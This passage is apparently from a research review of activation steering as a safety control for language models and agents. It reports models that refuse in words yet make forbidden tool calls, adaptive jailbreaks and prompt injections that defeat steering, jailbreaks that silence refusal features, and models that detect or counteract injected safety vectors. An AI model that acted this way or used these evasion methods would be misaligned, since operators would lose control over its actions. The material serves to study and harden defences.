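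Steering can act on the reasoning too. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), steering reduced unsafe content in both the reasoning and the final answers of the three models tested, including on prompts from sources outside the training data. An operator who measures only the final answers wouldn't know whether steering had also made the reasoning safer.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Tool calls are a more serious gap, because developers mostly train and test refusal on text. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models mock tools in six fields, such as finance and education, and collected 17,420 results in February 2026. They used fixed rules to decide whether each tool call was forbidden. Even with a system prompt that told the models to check authorisation first, 219 of roughly 4,500 jailbreak runs combined a refusal in words with a forbidden call. When the system prompt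 encouraged tool use instead, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 79 per cent of the runs in which it refused in words, compared with 7 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of the refusals came after the call, too late to prevent it.

None of those models was steered. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) connected the same gap to the refusal direction. They wrote 2,304 prompts in matched sets, with the same kind of request appearing once as plain chat and twice with tools available. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, between 10 per cent (Command R 7B) and 52 per cent (Qwen3 14B) led to an unsafe tool call under ordinary prompting. In one case, a user asked Gemma to pull a patient's full record quietly, without an access request. Gemma refused in writing but, in the same turn, called the retrieval tool with the option for protected health information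 switched on.

Gupta and colleagues then took a refusal direction from the chat prompts and measured projections along it when tools were available. These were lower than in chat for four of the five models. In all five, a lower projection predicted an unsafe call. When an unsafe run was compared with a safe one, the unsafe run had the lower projection 76 to 86 per cent of the time. So the direction carries some information about actions, but using it to control them worked less well. The table compares no steering with the strongest steering tested that kept the output mostly coherent.

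| Model | Harmful requests that led to an unsafe call | Harmless requests that led to any tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 54% → 24% | 66% → 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 27% → 1% | 51% → 5% |
| Command R 7B | 12% → 4% | 42% → 40% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12% → 4% | 39% → 7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52% → 2% | 93% → 12% |

Steering made Mistral and Llama safe mainly by stopping them from calling tools. Llama still made calls on a few harmful requests, and 80 per cent of those calls were unsafe, up from 67 per cent without steering. Command R kept calling tools, but the share of harmless requests it refused rose from 3 to 18 per cent. Weaker steering on Mistral cut unsafe calls from 27 to 17 per cent without reducing harmless tool use, which would be worthwhile as risk reduction.

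A different vector might have worked better, because the automatic procedure chose layers more than 80 per cent of the way through each model, much later than the middle layers that usually work best. At those layers, only Command R's direction passed the test for side effects that Arditi and colleagues use. The chat and tool prompts also differed in wording, so the tools may not account for the whole gap.

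### Vectors built from tool calls

Bonás and colleagues derived their steering direction from actions instead of chat. They wrote scenarios with tools in five languages, recorded the activation just before each reply, and weighted it by how often the model then proposed an unsafe call. Subtracting the resulting direction reduced unsafe calls in Llama 3.1 8B. Across all their interventions, accuracy on legitimate tool tasks fell by at most 2.8 points. The models and tests differ from those of Gupta and colleagues, but the contrast suggests that deriving the direction from examples of the right kind of behaviour matters a great deal.

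Steering is also less effective when the direction comes from a different language. On Llama 3.1 8B, a direction built from prompts in the same language lowered the rate of unsafe calls by 44 percentage points on average, and one from another language lowered it by 20. Transfer was weakest for Hindi, where the Hindi direction lowered the rate by 40 points and directions from the other languages lowered it by only 5. An operator who tested only in Spanish and Portuguese, where transfer was strongest, would miss this weakness. A direction built from all five languages lowered the rate by 22 points in Arabic, which had supplied no examples, although only 11 test scenarios had Arabic translations.

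The size of these effects is uncertain, because other language models judged which calls were unsafe. On Llama 3.1 70B, the estimated reduction ranged from 12 to 39 points depending on the judge. In a separate benchmark where the tools ran in simulated environments, steering lowered Llama 3.1 8B's share of unsafe runs from 59.5 to 41.5 per cent, which is real progress on actions but still leaves many runs unsafe.

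Other researchers steer whether a model uses a tool. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) reports a steering direction that still worked on new tasks, interfaces and kinds of request. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) builds a separate vector for each type of tool. Both methods could reduce unnecessary calls, but a security policy usually has to distinguish permitted from forbidden calls to the same tool.

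### When the activations can't contain the answer

Sometimes nothing inside the model distinguishes a forbidden action from an allowed one. Ray's payments assistant, for example, may send each recipient up to $500 a day. It has sent a supplier $450 today, and the user asks it to send another $100. The transfer breaks the cap at 11.59 p.m. but is allowed at 12.01 a.m., because a new day has begun.

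If the prompt doesn't include the time, the model receives the same tokens in both cases and computes the same activations, apart from rounding. A steering method that works only on activations must then treat the two alike:

$$h_{11.59} = h_{12.01} \quad\Rightarrow\quad f(h_{11.59}) = f(h_{12.01})$$

Here $f$ stands for any steering rule, however elaborate. It can only discourage both transfers or neither, whatever the training examples, layer or strength.

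The operator could add the time and the day's total to the prompt. The activations might then reflect them, but only as written in the prompt. The total can be out of date, and the same prompt can include an email whose sender claims that the bank has reset it. Ray's gate avoids both problems by taking the date from a trusted clock and the total from its own records.

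## Does steering hold up against adversarial prompts?

The harmful prompts in PatchBench were hard for steering to handle, but nobody had designed them to defeat it. A determined attacker would write prompts for that purpose and keep revising them until one worked.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

Researchers usually start with a fixed attack set, a collection of prompts that they prepare in advance and send to the defended model. Let $s(x)$ be 1 if prompt $x$ gets a harmful answer from the defended model and 0 if it doesn't. A fixed test over a set $D$ measures an average, while the attacker cares about a maximum over $X$, all the prompts that they could write for the same purpose:

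$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} s(x) \qquad \text{versus} \qquad \max_{x \in X} s(x)$$

Nobody can compute the maximum, because $X$ is far too large. An adaptive attack searches for it by trying prompts on the defended model and using the responses to improve the next ones. One success shows that the maximum is 1, but a failure shows only that this search found nothing within its budget. Anderson made the same complaint about tiger teams. Adaptive results are therefore still optimistic about the defense, but they at least estimate the maximum, which is the right quantity to measure.

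In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) examined a defence that reads activations and had a reported attack success rate of 0 per cent in some settings. They found that attacks adapted to the defence succeeded 46 per cent of the time on average.

An attack can also be heavily optimised without being adapted to the defence. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports on a suffix tuned to make a model begin its reply by agreeing. The attack succeeded 97.5 per cent of the time with no defence, 100 per cent with CAST and 6.5 per cent with the paper's own conditional steering. The last result is strong, but the suffix was not tuned to get past the steering, so an attack tuned to do both might succeed more often.

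### Barrier steering under both tests

Tran and colleagues tested barrier steering, which trains a small network to mark out a safe region of activation space, against both fixed and adaptive prompts. They split 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, into 320 for training the barrier and 80 for testing it. Nine attack methods, including automated suffix searches, jailbreaks written by people, and direct requests, supplied the prompts for both parts. The fixed test therefore used new requests but attack methods already used in training. The adaptive test used a tenth method, kept out of training, which optimises its prompts against the model while the steering is running.

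The table gives percentages without and with barrier steering. Over-refusal is the share of 250 safe but alarming-sounding questions that the model refused.

| Model | Fixed attack success | Adaptive attack success | Over-refusal | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70.0 → 53.0 | 28.0 → 32.0 | 71.9 → 71.9 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74.0 → 19.6 | 20.4 → 21.0 | 64.7 → 63.1 |
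| Llama2-7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72.0 → 1.6 | 41.6 → 43.4 | 46.5 → 46.6 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62.0 → 24.8 | 27.6 → 29.4 | 55.7 → 55.7 |

In the fixed test (the first column of results), the defence appears to nearly solve the problem, and it works best on Gemma and worst on Llama. Under adaptive attack, the order of the four models is exactly reversed. Four models are too few to draw conclusions from the reversal itself, but the fixed test clearly didn't predict which model would best resist adaptive attack.

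Part of the gap may be because the barrier wasn't trained on the adaptive attack, and the experiment doesn't separate this effect from the effect of adaptation. This hardly matters for an operator, since real attackers aren't limited to methods in the training data either.

The averages also hide large differences between training runs. On Gemma, the adaptive attack's average of 53 per cent has a standard deviation of 23 points over five runs. On Ministral, one of the nine fixed methods succeeded 6.5 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 14.5 points. Five non-negative numbers can have that mean and spread only if four are zero and the fifth is about 32.5, so four barriers stopped this attack completely and a fifth, trained the same way, let about a third of the attempts through. Because barriers trained the same way can differ this much, an operator needs to test the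 specific barrier they trained.

Two details of the set-up probably make the results look better than they are. Tran and colleagues state that they used a steering strength of 0.01, but the rows for Gemma, Ministral and Llama match their separate results for 0.1. At 0.01, adaptive attacks succeeded 73 per cent of the time on Gemma, 61 on Ministral and 19 on Llama. For Gemma and Llama, 0.1 gave the lowest adaptive attack success of the seven strengths tested. The same classifier also labelled the training data and graded the test answers, so any kind of harm it overlooks is missing from both the labels and the grades.

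### How other defences did

Tran and colleagues ran the adaptive attack against six other defences. The cells give its success rate in per cent.

| Defence | Gemma-2-9B | Ministral-8B | Llama2-7B | Qwen2-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 74 | 72 | 62 |
| Safety reminders in the prompt | 66 | 74 | 2 | 40 |
| Circuit Breaker | 56 | 66 | 68 | 49 |
| Fixed addition | 62 | 78 | 70 | 58 |
| Directional ablation | 32 | 80 | 80 | 60 |
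| ReFT-r1 | 65 | 68 | 36 | 49 |
| SaP | 67 | 70 | 76 | 63 |
| Barrier steering | 53 | 20 | 2 | 25 |

Circuit Breaker fine-tunes the model to divert activations that lead to harmful answers. SaP is the method most similar to barrier steering, but it uses flat boundaries instead of curved ones. On Qwen, SaP cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 24 to 5 per cent but barely changed the success rate of adaptive attacks.

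Barrier steering did best on three models. On Gemma, directional ablation did better, cutting the success rate of adaptive attacks to 32 per cent, but it also lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 74 to 50 per cent. Plain safety reminders nearly matched barrier steering on Llama, but they made the model refuse 68 per cent of the safe questions.

With barrier steering, Qwen's score on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K fell from 25 to 13 per cent, while its MMLU score didn't change. Fixed addition, directional ablation and SaP all showed much the same drop, as did barrier steering at its weakest setting, so the cause may be something the steering experiments shared.

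The gains depend on how activations are steered as well as when. When Tran and colleagues used the trained barrier on Gemma just to trigger fixed addition, the success rate of fixed attacks fell only from 19.5 to 18.2 per cent. Using it to trigger ablation lowered the rate to 12.5 per cent, and moving each activation in a direction computed for that activation lowered it to zero.

Steering takes little compute. It adds 2.4 milliseconds per steered token, compared with 191 for SaP at its usual setting. Generating a full set of answers on Qwen took 39 seconds with steering, 35 without it, and 102 with SaP.

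### Turning up the strength

An operator facing a 25 per cent success rate for adaptive attacks might increase the steering strength. Tran and colleagues tried this on Qwen2-1.5B. All results are percentages.

| Steering strength | Fixed attack success | Adaptive attack success | Over-refusal | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 23.9 | 62.0 | 27.6 | 55.7 |
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 56.8 | 28.0 | 55.7 |
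| 0.01 | 0.7 | 24.8 | 29.4 | 55.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 12.7 | 60.1 | 50.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.0 | 4.7 | 66.5 | 45.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 69.7 | 43.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.0 | 9.3 | 74.1 | 40.5 |
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 76.9 | 37.8 |

In the earlier worked example of barrier steering, a strength of 0.5 required a step of at least 1 back towards safety. A strength of 0.01 would require a step of only 0.02, which does little more than stop the activation from drifting further out.

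At 0.3, the adaptive attack almost never works, but the model refuses seven in ten safe questions and its MMLU score falls by 12 points. Guessing would score 25 per cent on this four-option test, so the model has lost about two fifths of its margin over guessing. Some of the robustness presumably comes from the model refusing anything that sounds alarming.

The second column is the best argument in these data for adaptive testing. The fixed attack succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time at every strength, so a team that tuned steering strength against that attack alone would have no reason to go above 0.001, the setting with the smallest side effects. At that setting, the adaptive attack still succeeds 57 per cent of the time.

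Stronger steering does not always help. On Gemma, adaptive attacks succeeded between 53 and 73 per cent of the time across all seven steering strengths, with no clear trend.

### Why a prompt can defeat the defence

When the kernel checks a request for the payroll file, it looks up the user's identity in records that the user's program can't change. Steering has no such records. The activation $h = F(x)$ is computed from the prompt $x$, so the attacker's text determines the number that the barrier tests, $b(F(x))$.

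This gives an attacker two ways to get past the defence. A prompt can produce activations that fall inside the learned safe region and still lead to a harmful answer. The defence then never acts, so steering harder can't help, as with the requests that CAST's test misses. Or the activations can fall outside the region, and the correction can fail to change the answer because it is too weak or points in the wrong direction. The results for Qwen look like the second case and those for Gemma more like the first, although Tran and colleagues don't report how often the barrier triggered during the attacks.

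More training data would shrink the first gap without closing it. Each barrier learned from about 2.75 million labelled activations, but these all came from the same nine attack methods, and an attacker can look for others. Tran and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against treating near-zero success rates for fixed attacks as absolute robustness. Their theorem applies to the learned region rather than the model's output text.

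Attackers are constrained, however, because they can choose only the prompt's words, not set the activations directly, and those words must convey a harmful request well enough for the model to fulfil it. A defence can exploit this constraint. Derya and Sunar built a detector that compares a prompt's activations with the refusal direction at several layers and token positions. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector succeeded 7 per cent of the time and needed 13 times as much computation.

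### Safety features that go quiet

In *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, Swain and Dutta (2026) give a more detailed account of what a jailbreak does inside a model. They used transcoders, which break a layer's computation into many thousands of separate features, about 99 per cent of them inactive on any given prompt. A feature may be inactive because nothing in the prompt calls for it or because other features are suppressing it, and tools that examine only active features can't distinguish the two cases.

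To separate the two, they measure how strongly the prompt drives a feature $f$ and how strongly other features suppress it:

$$\text{drive} = e_f \cdot r \qquad\qquad \text{suppression} = \sum_s |w_{s \to f}|\, a_s$$

Here $e_f$ is the pattern that the feature responds to and $r$ is the residual stream averaged over the prompt. The sum runs over the active features that inhibit $f$, each with activity $a_s$ and an inhibiting connection of strength $w_{s \to f}$. A feature with high drive and high suppression would be active if other features did not inhibit it. Swain and Dutta multiply standardised drive, standardised suppression and the share of refusals that turn into compliance when they switch the feature off. The product picks out suppressed features that matter for safety.

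They tested the idea in three steps:

- On five models, they switched off 50 candidate features one at a time. Between 78 and 100 per cent of the candidates turned at least one refusal into compliance, and a single feature on Gemma-3-4B did so in 82.5 per cent of trials.
- They compared refused requests with successful jailbreaks that asked for the same thing. On Qwen3-8B, six of ten important features became less active under the jailbreak, and the suppression on those six had risen to between 1.9 and 3.3 times its earlier level. The other four became more active.
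- They left the prompt alone and amplified the suppressing features eightfold. This turned 29 per cent of refusals into compliance, against 5 per cent when they amplified random features.

A jailbreak can work partly by suppressing the features that would have produced a refusal, without activating anything that looks harmful. A defence that watches only for harmful-looking activations could therefore miss it. Refusal is also harder to restore than to suppress. When Swain and Dutta restored a single suppressed feature, the model rarely went back to refusing, which suggests that refusal depends on several features. A steering vector averaged over many refusals probably affects several of them at once, but Swain and Dutta did not test a steered model, so their work explains how steering could fail but does not show that it does.

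It also offers some encouragement, because the drive is calculated from the residual stream and can still contain evidence that a request is harmful when the feature that normally detects it is inactive. On Gemma-2-2B, a probe given drive and suppression as well as the safety score ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one 79 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for a probe given only the features' activity.

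### Steering with no test to evade

If attackers can fool the test that decides when to steer, one option is to steer without a test. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) does this for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an agent will read. It finds a direction associated with treating text as an instruction and subtracts it from every token of every tool result while the model reads the prompt. It does not steer the user's own messages.

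Russinovich then attacked the defence with a program that rewrites each injection against the running agent, up to six times. The defence cut the attack's success rate from 67 to 17.5 per cent on gpt-oss-20b and from 73 to 19 per cent on Qwen3-30B, but only from 38 to 31 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B. On gpt-oss-20b, an attacker who knew the exact vector and its strength, and used the model's gradients, succeeded in 2 of 52 episodes. The protection on that model evidently doesn't depend on keeping the vector secret.

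On gpt-oss-20b, steering was better at stopping attempts to make the agent call a tool of the attacker's choosing than attempts to change a detail in a call it was going to make anyway. Russinovich tried 24 wordings on each of 18 cases and counted a case as lost if any wording worked. With steering, attempts to make the agent call the attacker's tool succeeded in 3 cases. Attempts to change a detail succeeded in 13, compared with all 18 when there was no defence. Steering cut the success rate per attempt from 71 to 30 per cent, but with 24 tries per case, this prevented only five losses.

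If an invoice contains the attacker's account number but doesn't tell the payments assistant to do anything, a vector that makes text seem less like an instruction has little to change. Russinovich's probes could detect the decision to use the attacker's value only when the model was writing that value into the call, and steering at that point didn't remove the decision either. SecAlign, a defence that fine-tunes the model, failed in only 1 of the 18 cases, though its training had included similar wordings.

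### Training the activations to stay put

Fine-tuning can also address the underlying weakness, which is that a change of wording moves the activations. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, pair a plain harmful request $x$ with a disguised version $x'$, and train the model to minimise

$$\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t} \lVert h_{\text{new}}(x')_{\ell,t} - h_{\text{old}}(x)_{\ell,t} \rVert^2$$

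The sums run over all layers $\ell$ and the last few tokens $t$, typically about six, which mark the end of the user's message and the start of the reply and are identical in both prompts. By the time the model begins to answer, the disguised request should affect its later computation in the same way as the plain one, which the model has already learned to refuse. About 100 pairs per model were enough, along with 100 ordinary instructions to limit side effects.

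For the adaptive test, Shah and colleagues trained a separate attacking model against each defended model. Each attacker had 40 attempts at each harmful request, and one success counted as a break. For prompt injection, a similar attacker had 8 attempts. The cells give the percentage broken, before and after training.

| Model | Adaptive jailbreaks | Adaptive prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94 → 1 | 100 → 37 |
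| Qwen3-8B | 100 → 0 | 96 → 59 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 → 14 | 100 → 63 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88 → 33 | 100 → 96 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97 → 0 | 91 → 50 |

The jailbreak results are far better than most steering results, though the models and attacks differ too much for a direct comparison. Even where no attacks succeeded, the true success rate could still be as high as 4 per cent, given the number of requests tested. Prompt injection remained a serious problem everywhere. The jailbreak training also lowered MMLU scores by 3 to 8 points, and Shah and colleagues didn't test attackers who could use the defended model's gradients.

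The defence still worked when a model's written reasoning was replaced with reasoning that favoured compliance. All five models refused at least 98 per cent of the jailbreaks, which suggests that the decision to refuse is made before the reasoning starts.

This method changes the model's weights, so it loses one of steering's main advantages. But Shah and colleagues found that its effect on Qwen3-8B was close to a shift along a single direction at each layer, which they could add to the original model as ordinary steering. At a steering strength of 10, the original model refused almost all jailbreaks, but also about 21 per cent of harmless prompts. At a strength of 5, it refused roughly half of the jailbreaks and almost no harmless prompts. The effect was less clean on three of the other four models. All of these steering trials used fixed jailbreaks, so it is still unknown whether the steered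 model would resist an attacker as well as the trained one does.

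## Can the steered model notice or counteract the steering?

An attacker acts on a steered model through its prompt. The model's own later layers may also alter the steering vector's effect before it reaches the output. A classical monitor avoids this problem because it runs in isolation from the program it governs. The kernel, for example, has its own memory, which the program can't touch. When the kernel refuses to open the payroll file, it returns an error, so the program always has evidence of the check but still can't open the file.

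Steering is only partly isolated from the model. The model can't edit the vector or the code that adds it while computing an answer, but the addition changes the residual stream, and every later layer can respond to that change. Noticing the steering would be harmless if the model could do nothing about it, so the evidence on detection has to be considered separately from the evidence on resistance.

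### What later layers do to a push

Suppose that engineers add $\alpha v$ to the activation $h$ at one layer, and that each later layer $k$ adds its own result $u_k$. The final activation is

$$h_{\text{final}} = h + \alpha v + \sum_k u_k$$

Each $u_k$ depends on a residual stream that already contains the push, so later layers may add a vector in the opposite direction. If a push of 3 along $v$ causes each of ten later layers to add 0.25 less along $v$ than it otherwise would, only 0.5 of the original 3 remains.

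A model can counteract steering without being aware of it. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers deleted parts of a model and later parts made up for some of the loss, an effect called self-repair or the Hydra effect. One explanation attributes part of this recovery to the routine rescaling of activations between steps. *Stories in Space* (2026) reports a similar effect for steering. Steering applied at a single layer was detectable there but faded within a few layers and left the model's behaviour unchanged, while steering applied across a range of layers lasted to the output. *CircuitSteer* (2026) steers several layers in succession for this reason.

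Later layers can even reverse the effect of steering. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) identifies 15 combinations of model and concept in which a vector pointed towards examples of the concept and separated them well from other text, but adding it steered the model away from the concept. An operator can detect this inversion with little compute, before the model generates any text, by measuring how the added vector changes activations in later layers.

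### Recovery in the middle of an answer

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, describe a more visible form of resistance, in which a model breaks off and starts its answer again while the steering is still running. They took their steering directions from a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a very large set:

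$$h \approx b + \sum_i a_i d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the fixed direction of feature $i$, $a_i$ is how active the feature is, and $b$ is a constant. Almost all of the $a_i$ are zero for any one activation, which tends to make the features interpretable. For example, a feature might be active mainly on cooking terms, and adding its direction steers the model towards cooking.

McKenzie and colleagues asked five models 38 how-to questions while adding an unrelated feature at every generated token. They set the strength for each feature so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 for relevance. Another language model scored each attempt and marked where an answer explicitly started again. Llama-3.3-70B started again in 7.4 per cent of about 4,900 answers, and it both started again and improved its score in 3.8 per cent. The four smaller models did so in fewer than 1 per cent. None of the 7,892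 answers generated without steering started again.

In one case, Llama was explaining how to calculate a probability while being steered with a feature for body positions. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then said it had made a mistake and gave a second explanation. That explanation scored 75, though it still included Snell's law, an unrelated law from optics.

McKenzie and colleagues looked for features involved in recovery by comparing answers paired with their own questions to answers shuffled among the questions, and identified 26. Holding all 26 at zero lowered restarts from 7.4 to 5.5 per cent and recoveries from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent, whereas zeroing random features of similar activity did not lower recoveries. The features therefore contribute, but about three quarters of the restarts happened without them. Only about half were more active on off-topic text and the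 rest were less active on it, so it would be an overstatement to call the set a detector of off-topic text.

The steered model probably notices that something is wrong mostly by reading what it has already written. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered copy of the model the off-topic openings as if it had written them, it started again 7 to 13.5 per cent of the time and nearly always succeeded. Steering made recovery rarer and less successful. In the matched comparison, the steered model started again only 2 to 3 per cent of the time and succeeded in about half of those cases.

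Under continued steering, text scored 8.7 for relevance with no helpful opening, 30.4 after an on-topic opening of matched length, and 54.5 after a natural restart. The gap between the last two scores suggests that something besides recent on-topic text helps the model stay on topic after a restart. But part of that gap may be a selection effect, because the natural restarts came from episodes in which the model recovered, while the comparison texts were not selected for success.

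If off-topic text is the main trigger, a safety vector is at more risk when the steered answer looks out of place. A refusal is a normal reply to a harmful request, but an honest admission looks much odder when the system prompt has ordered the model to deflect, which is the case Herbster and colleagues designed their vectors for. Honesty stayed elevated throughout their five-turn conversations, which is some reassurance, but McKenzie and colleagues did not test steering on safety-related behaviour.

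A prompt can encourage the model to resist steering. Adding one sentence that told the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic raised Llama's restarts to 31.7 per cent and its recoveries to 14.8 per cent. Users of a steered model can add such a sentence too, and an attacker could tell the model to start again whenever it finds itself refusing.

### Detecting an injected vector without training

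Models can sometimes also detect steering from their activations, before any odd text appears, according to Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). In the usual test, researchers tell the model that they may inject a "thought". They then add the vector for a concept such as bread and ask whether the model detects anything. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept in roughly 20 per cent of trials, with almost no false alarms.

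That paper studies the ability in Gemma 3 27B, which detected about 39 per cent of injections across 500 concepts and raised no false alarms. Before post-training (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant), the same model claimed to detect an injection about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not there was one. Another model, OLMo, first detected injections reliably when developers trained it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

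Detection works in two stages. Hundreds of thousands of features, called evidence carriers, become more active as steering grows stronger along the directions they respond to. They suppress a smaller group, the gate features, which promote the answer "No" by default, and enough suppression changes the answer to "Yes". When the researchers reset the top gate features to their unsteered activity, the detection rate fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent.

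Models seem to contain more evidence of steering than they report. At a lower steering strength, Gemma detected only 10.8 per cent of injections, but removing its refusal direction raised this to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3 per cent. A model's denial therefore doesn't show that the steering left no usable trace. Detection rates also vary widely with the concept and the settings. In tests on the same Gemma model, the blog post *avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering* found a setting for "silk" that clearly changed the text with no reported detections. For "garlic", nearly every setting that had a clear effect was detected more than 90 per cent of the time.

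Researchers disagree about what these reports measure. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials with no injection, where the prompt told the model it was obsessed with some topic. Models that had passed the usual test often mistook these prompts for injections, and still couldn't tell the two apart when "prompt manipulation" was an answer option. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that models could detect an anomaly without reliably identifying the concept, and tended to make up common, concrete ones. Even the detection may be illusory in small models, where *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) attributes it entirely to a general shift towards answering "yes".

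*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) avoided that shift by asking models which of ten positions in the prompt had received the vector. Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters chose correctly 44 to 66 per cent of the time on average, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The attention components that influenced whether the models reported a change were separate from those that influenced where they placed it. The test used only concepts that the models had located well in earlier trials, so the models would probably do worse on an arbitrary vector.

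A vague signal that something is unusual would be enough for a model to behave differently under steering, whether or not that counts as introspection. Cancelling the steering vector would be harder, because the model would have to produce an opposing change in its activations of roughly the right direction and size. Models do have some of the necessary control. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera et al., 2026) found that 25 open models could, to varying degrees and regardless of size, adjust a concept's strength in their own activations when told to. However, those models were given an instruction naming the concept, which a model under a hidden safety vector wouldn't have.

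### Training a model to detect steering

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models to report injected vectors, training on 500 concepts and testing on 121 others. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5 per cent of injections and named the concept in 71.2 per cent. None of the seven falsely reported an injection on unsteered prompts.

They then tested whether detection helped five of the models resist the steering. For each of 150 factual questions, they built a vector that pushed the model towards a particular wrong answer, and counted how often the model gave that answer. All figures are percentages, measured before and after the detection training.

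| Model | Injections detected | Steered to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0 → 90.8 | 14.1 → 39.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9 → 95.5 | 21.2 → 34.8 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0 → 50.0 | 33.0 → 45.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1 → 43.3 | 33.0 → 42.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6 → 85.5 | 24.2 → 28.6 |

Every model became easier to steer after training. Some of this increase comes from the scoring. At the highest strength, 55 per cent of the original Qwen 32B's answers were incoherent, so they didn't count as the targeted wrong answer. The trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer instead. The training also did general damage. Gemma's score on school mathematics problems fell from 82.8 to 13.0 per cent, and Qwen 32B complied with 23 per cent of harmful requests without any steering, up from 1 per cent. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that detection itself weakens a model,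 but it does show that a model can learn to report steering very accurately without gaining any protection from it.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa offer a plausible mechanism for how a model notices steering. In Gemma, steering vectors for different concepts gradually turned towards one shared direction over the later layers, and the model's report of being steered depended on that direction. Nothing in the model used this signal to counteract the steering.

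Their theory of detection also exposes a conflict with efforts to make steering gentler. In a simple statistical model, the strength of the signal available to a detector is

$$\alpha\sqrt{v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v}$$

where $\Sigma$ describes how activations normally vary. A push stands out most where activations hardly vary. In the earlier example for COAST, a push of 1 carried a damage penalty of 9 along one axis and 1 along the other. If the same matrix serves for both formulas, the signals are 1/3 and 1, so the push that COAST rates as least harmful is the easier one to detect.

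The trained detectors did not work on every kind of steering vector. Gemma detected 91 per cent of vectors built by logistic regression, the method Herbster and colleagues use, but only 1 per cent of those built by principal component analysis, the method behind CAST. The vectors tested were for concepts, so the figures may not hold for honesty or refusal vectors.

### Reasoning models and larger models

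Reasoning models can fail to notice steering, even though reasoning at length before answering gives them more chances to catch a mistake. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (Ou, 2026) tested six such models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Ou asked each model for a haiku on one topic and, at the end of the prompt, added activations that the model forms when it is about to write on another. When asked to quote the request, the models gave the injected topic in 47 of 48 combinations of model and topic. Among the four models whose poems Ou could score reliably, no poem returned fully to the real topic without a warning, and only 3 to 4 per cent did with one, even when the warning named the real topic.

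This fits the finding that restarts depend largely on reading. Ou's edit changed the apparent task before the model's first word, so the reasoning that followed was consistent with the changed task. In McKenzie and colleagues' experiments, the model still had the original question and could check its answer against it. A safety vector usually leaves the request intact too, so it would probably control the model less reliably than Ou's near-total success suggests.

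There is little evidence from the largest models. The blog post on avoiding detection quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports that suppressing representations of evaluation awareness, the recognition that a situation is a test, modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour. Steering evidently still affected that model. But McKenzie and colleagues cite earlier work in which contrastive activation addition became less effective as models grew. If larger models were recovering from steering silently, McKenzie and colleagues' own measure would miss it, because it counts only explicit restarts.

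### How much resistance matters for a safety vector

None of these experiments shows a model deliberately defeating a safety vector. The resistance that McKenzie and colleagues observed was rare, and it returned the model to the user's request. For an operator who wants to reduce risk, losing the effect in 4 per cent of answers would matter far less than the adaptive attacks that often got past barrier steering. But an operator who wants enforcement needs a guarantee that later layers won't counteract the steering, and nothing in the design provides one.

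A direct test would steer a large reasoning model towards honesty or refusal while the prompt pushed it the other way, then count how often the model restarted its answer and measure how much of the steering effect remained at later layers. If the model often recovered from the steering, or if a user could trigger recovery with a sentence, attackers could use this to bypass the enforcement. Researchers could also steer at a fixed strength and compare answers in which the model reported the steering with those in which it didn't. If steering worked less well when the model reported it, detection and resistance, which now look separate, would appear to be linked.

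A model is most likely to become resistant to steering through training. Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest that getting models to resist injected vectors, as well as detect them, would require training that rewards correct answers despite the vectors. A developer might accidentally do much the same by rewarding a model for completing tasks while a safety vector interferes with them. Training would then favour any change to the weights that cancelled the vector, whether or not the model could report its presence.

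## Does steering survive fine-tuning and tampering with its files?

Updating a model can weaken a safety vector even if the developer doesn't train the model to resist it. Engineers extract the vector from one set of weights, and different weights may turn the same text into different activations. An operating system's file permission checks don't have this problem, because updating a payroll program doesn't change the kernel or its permission lists.

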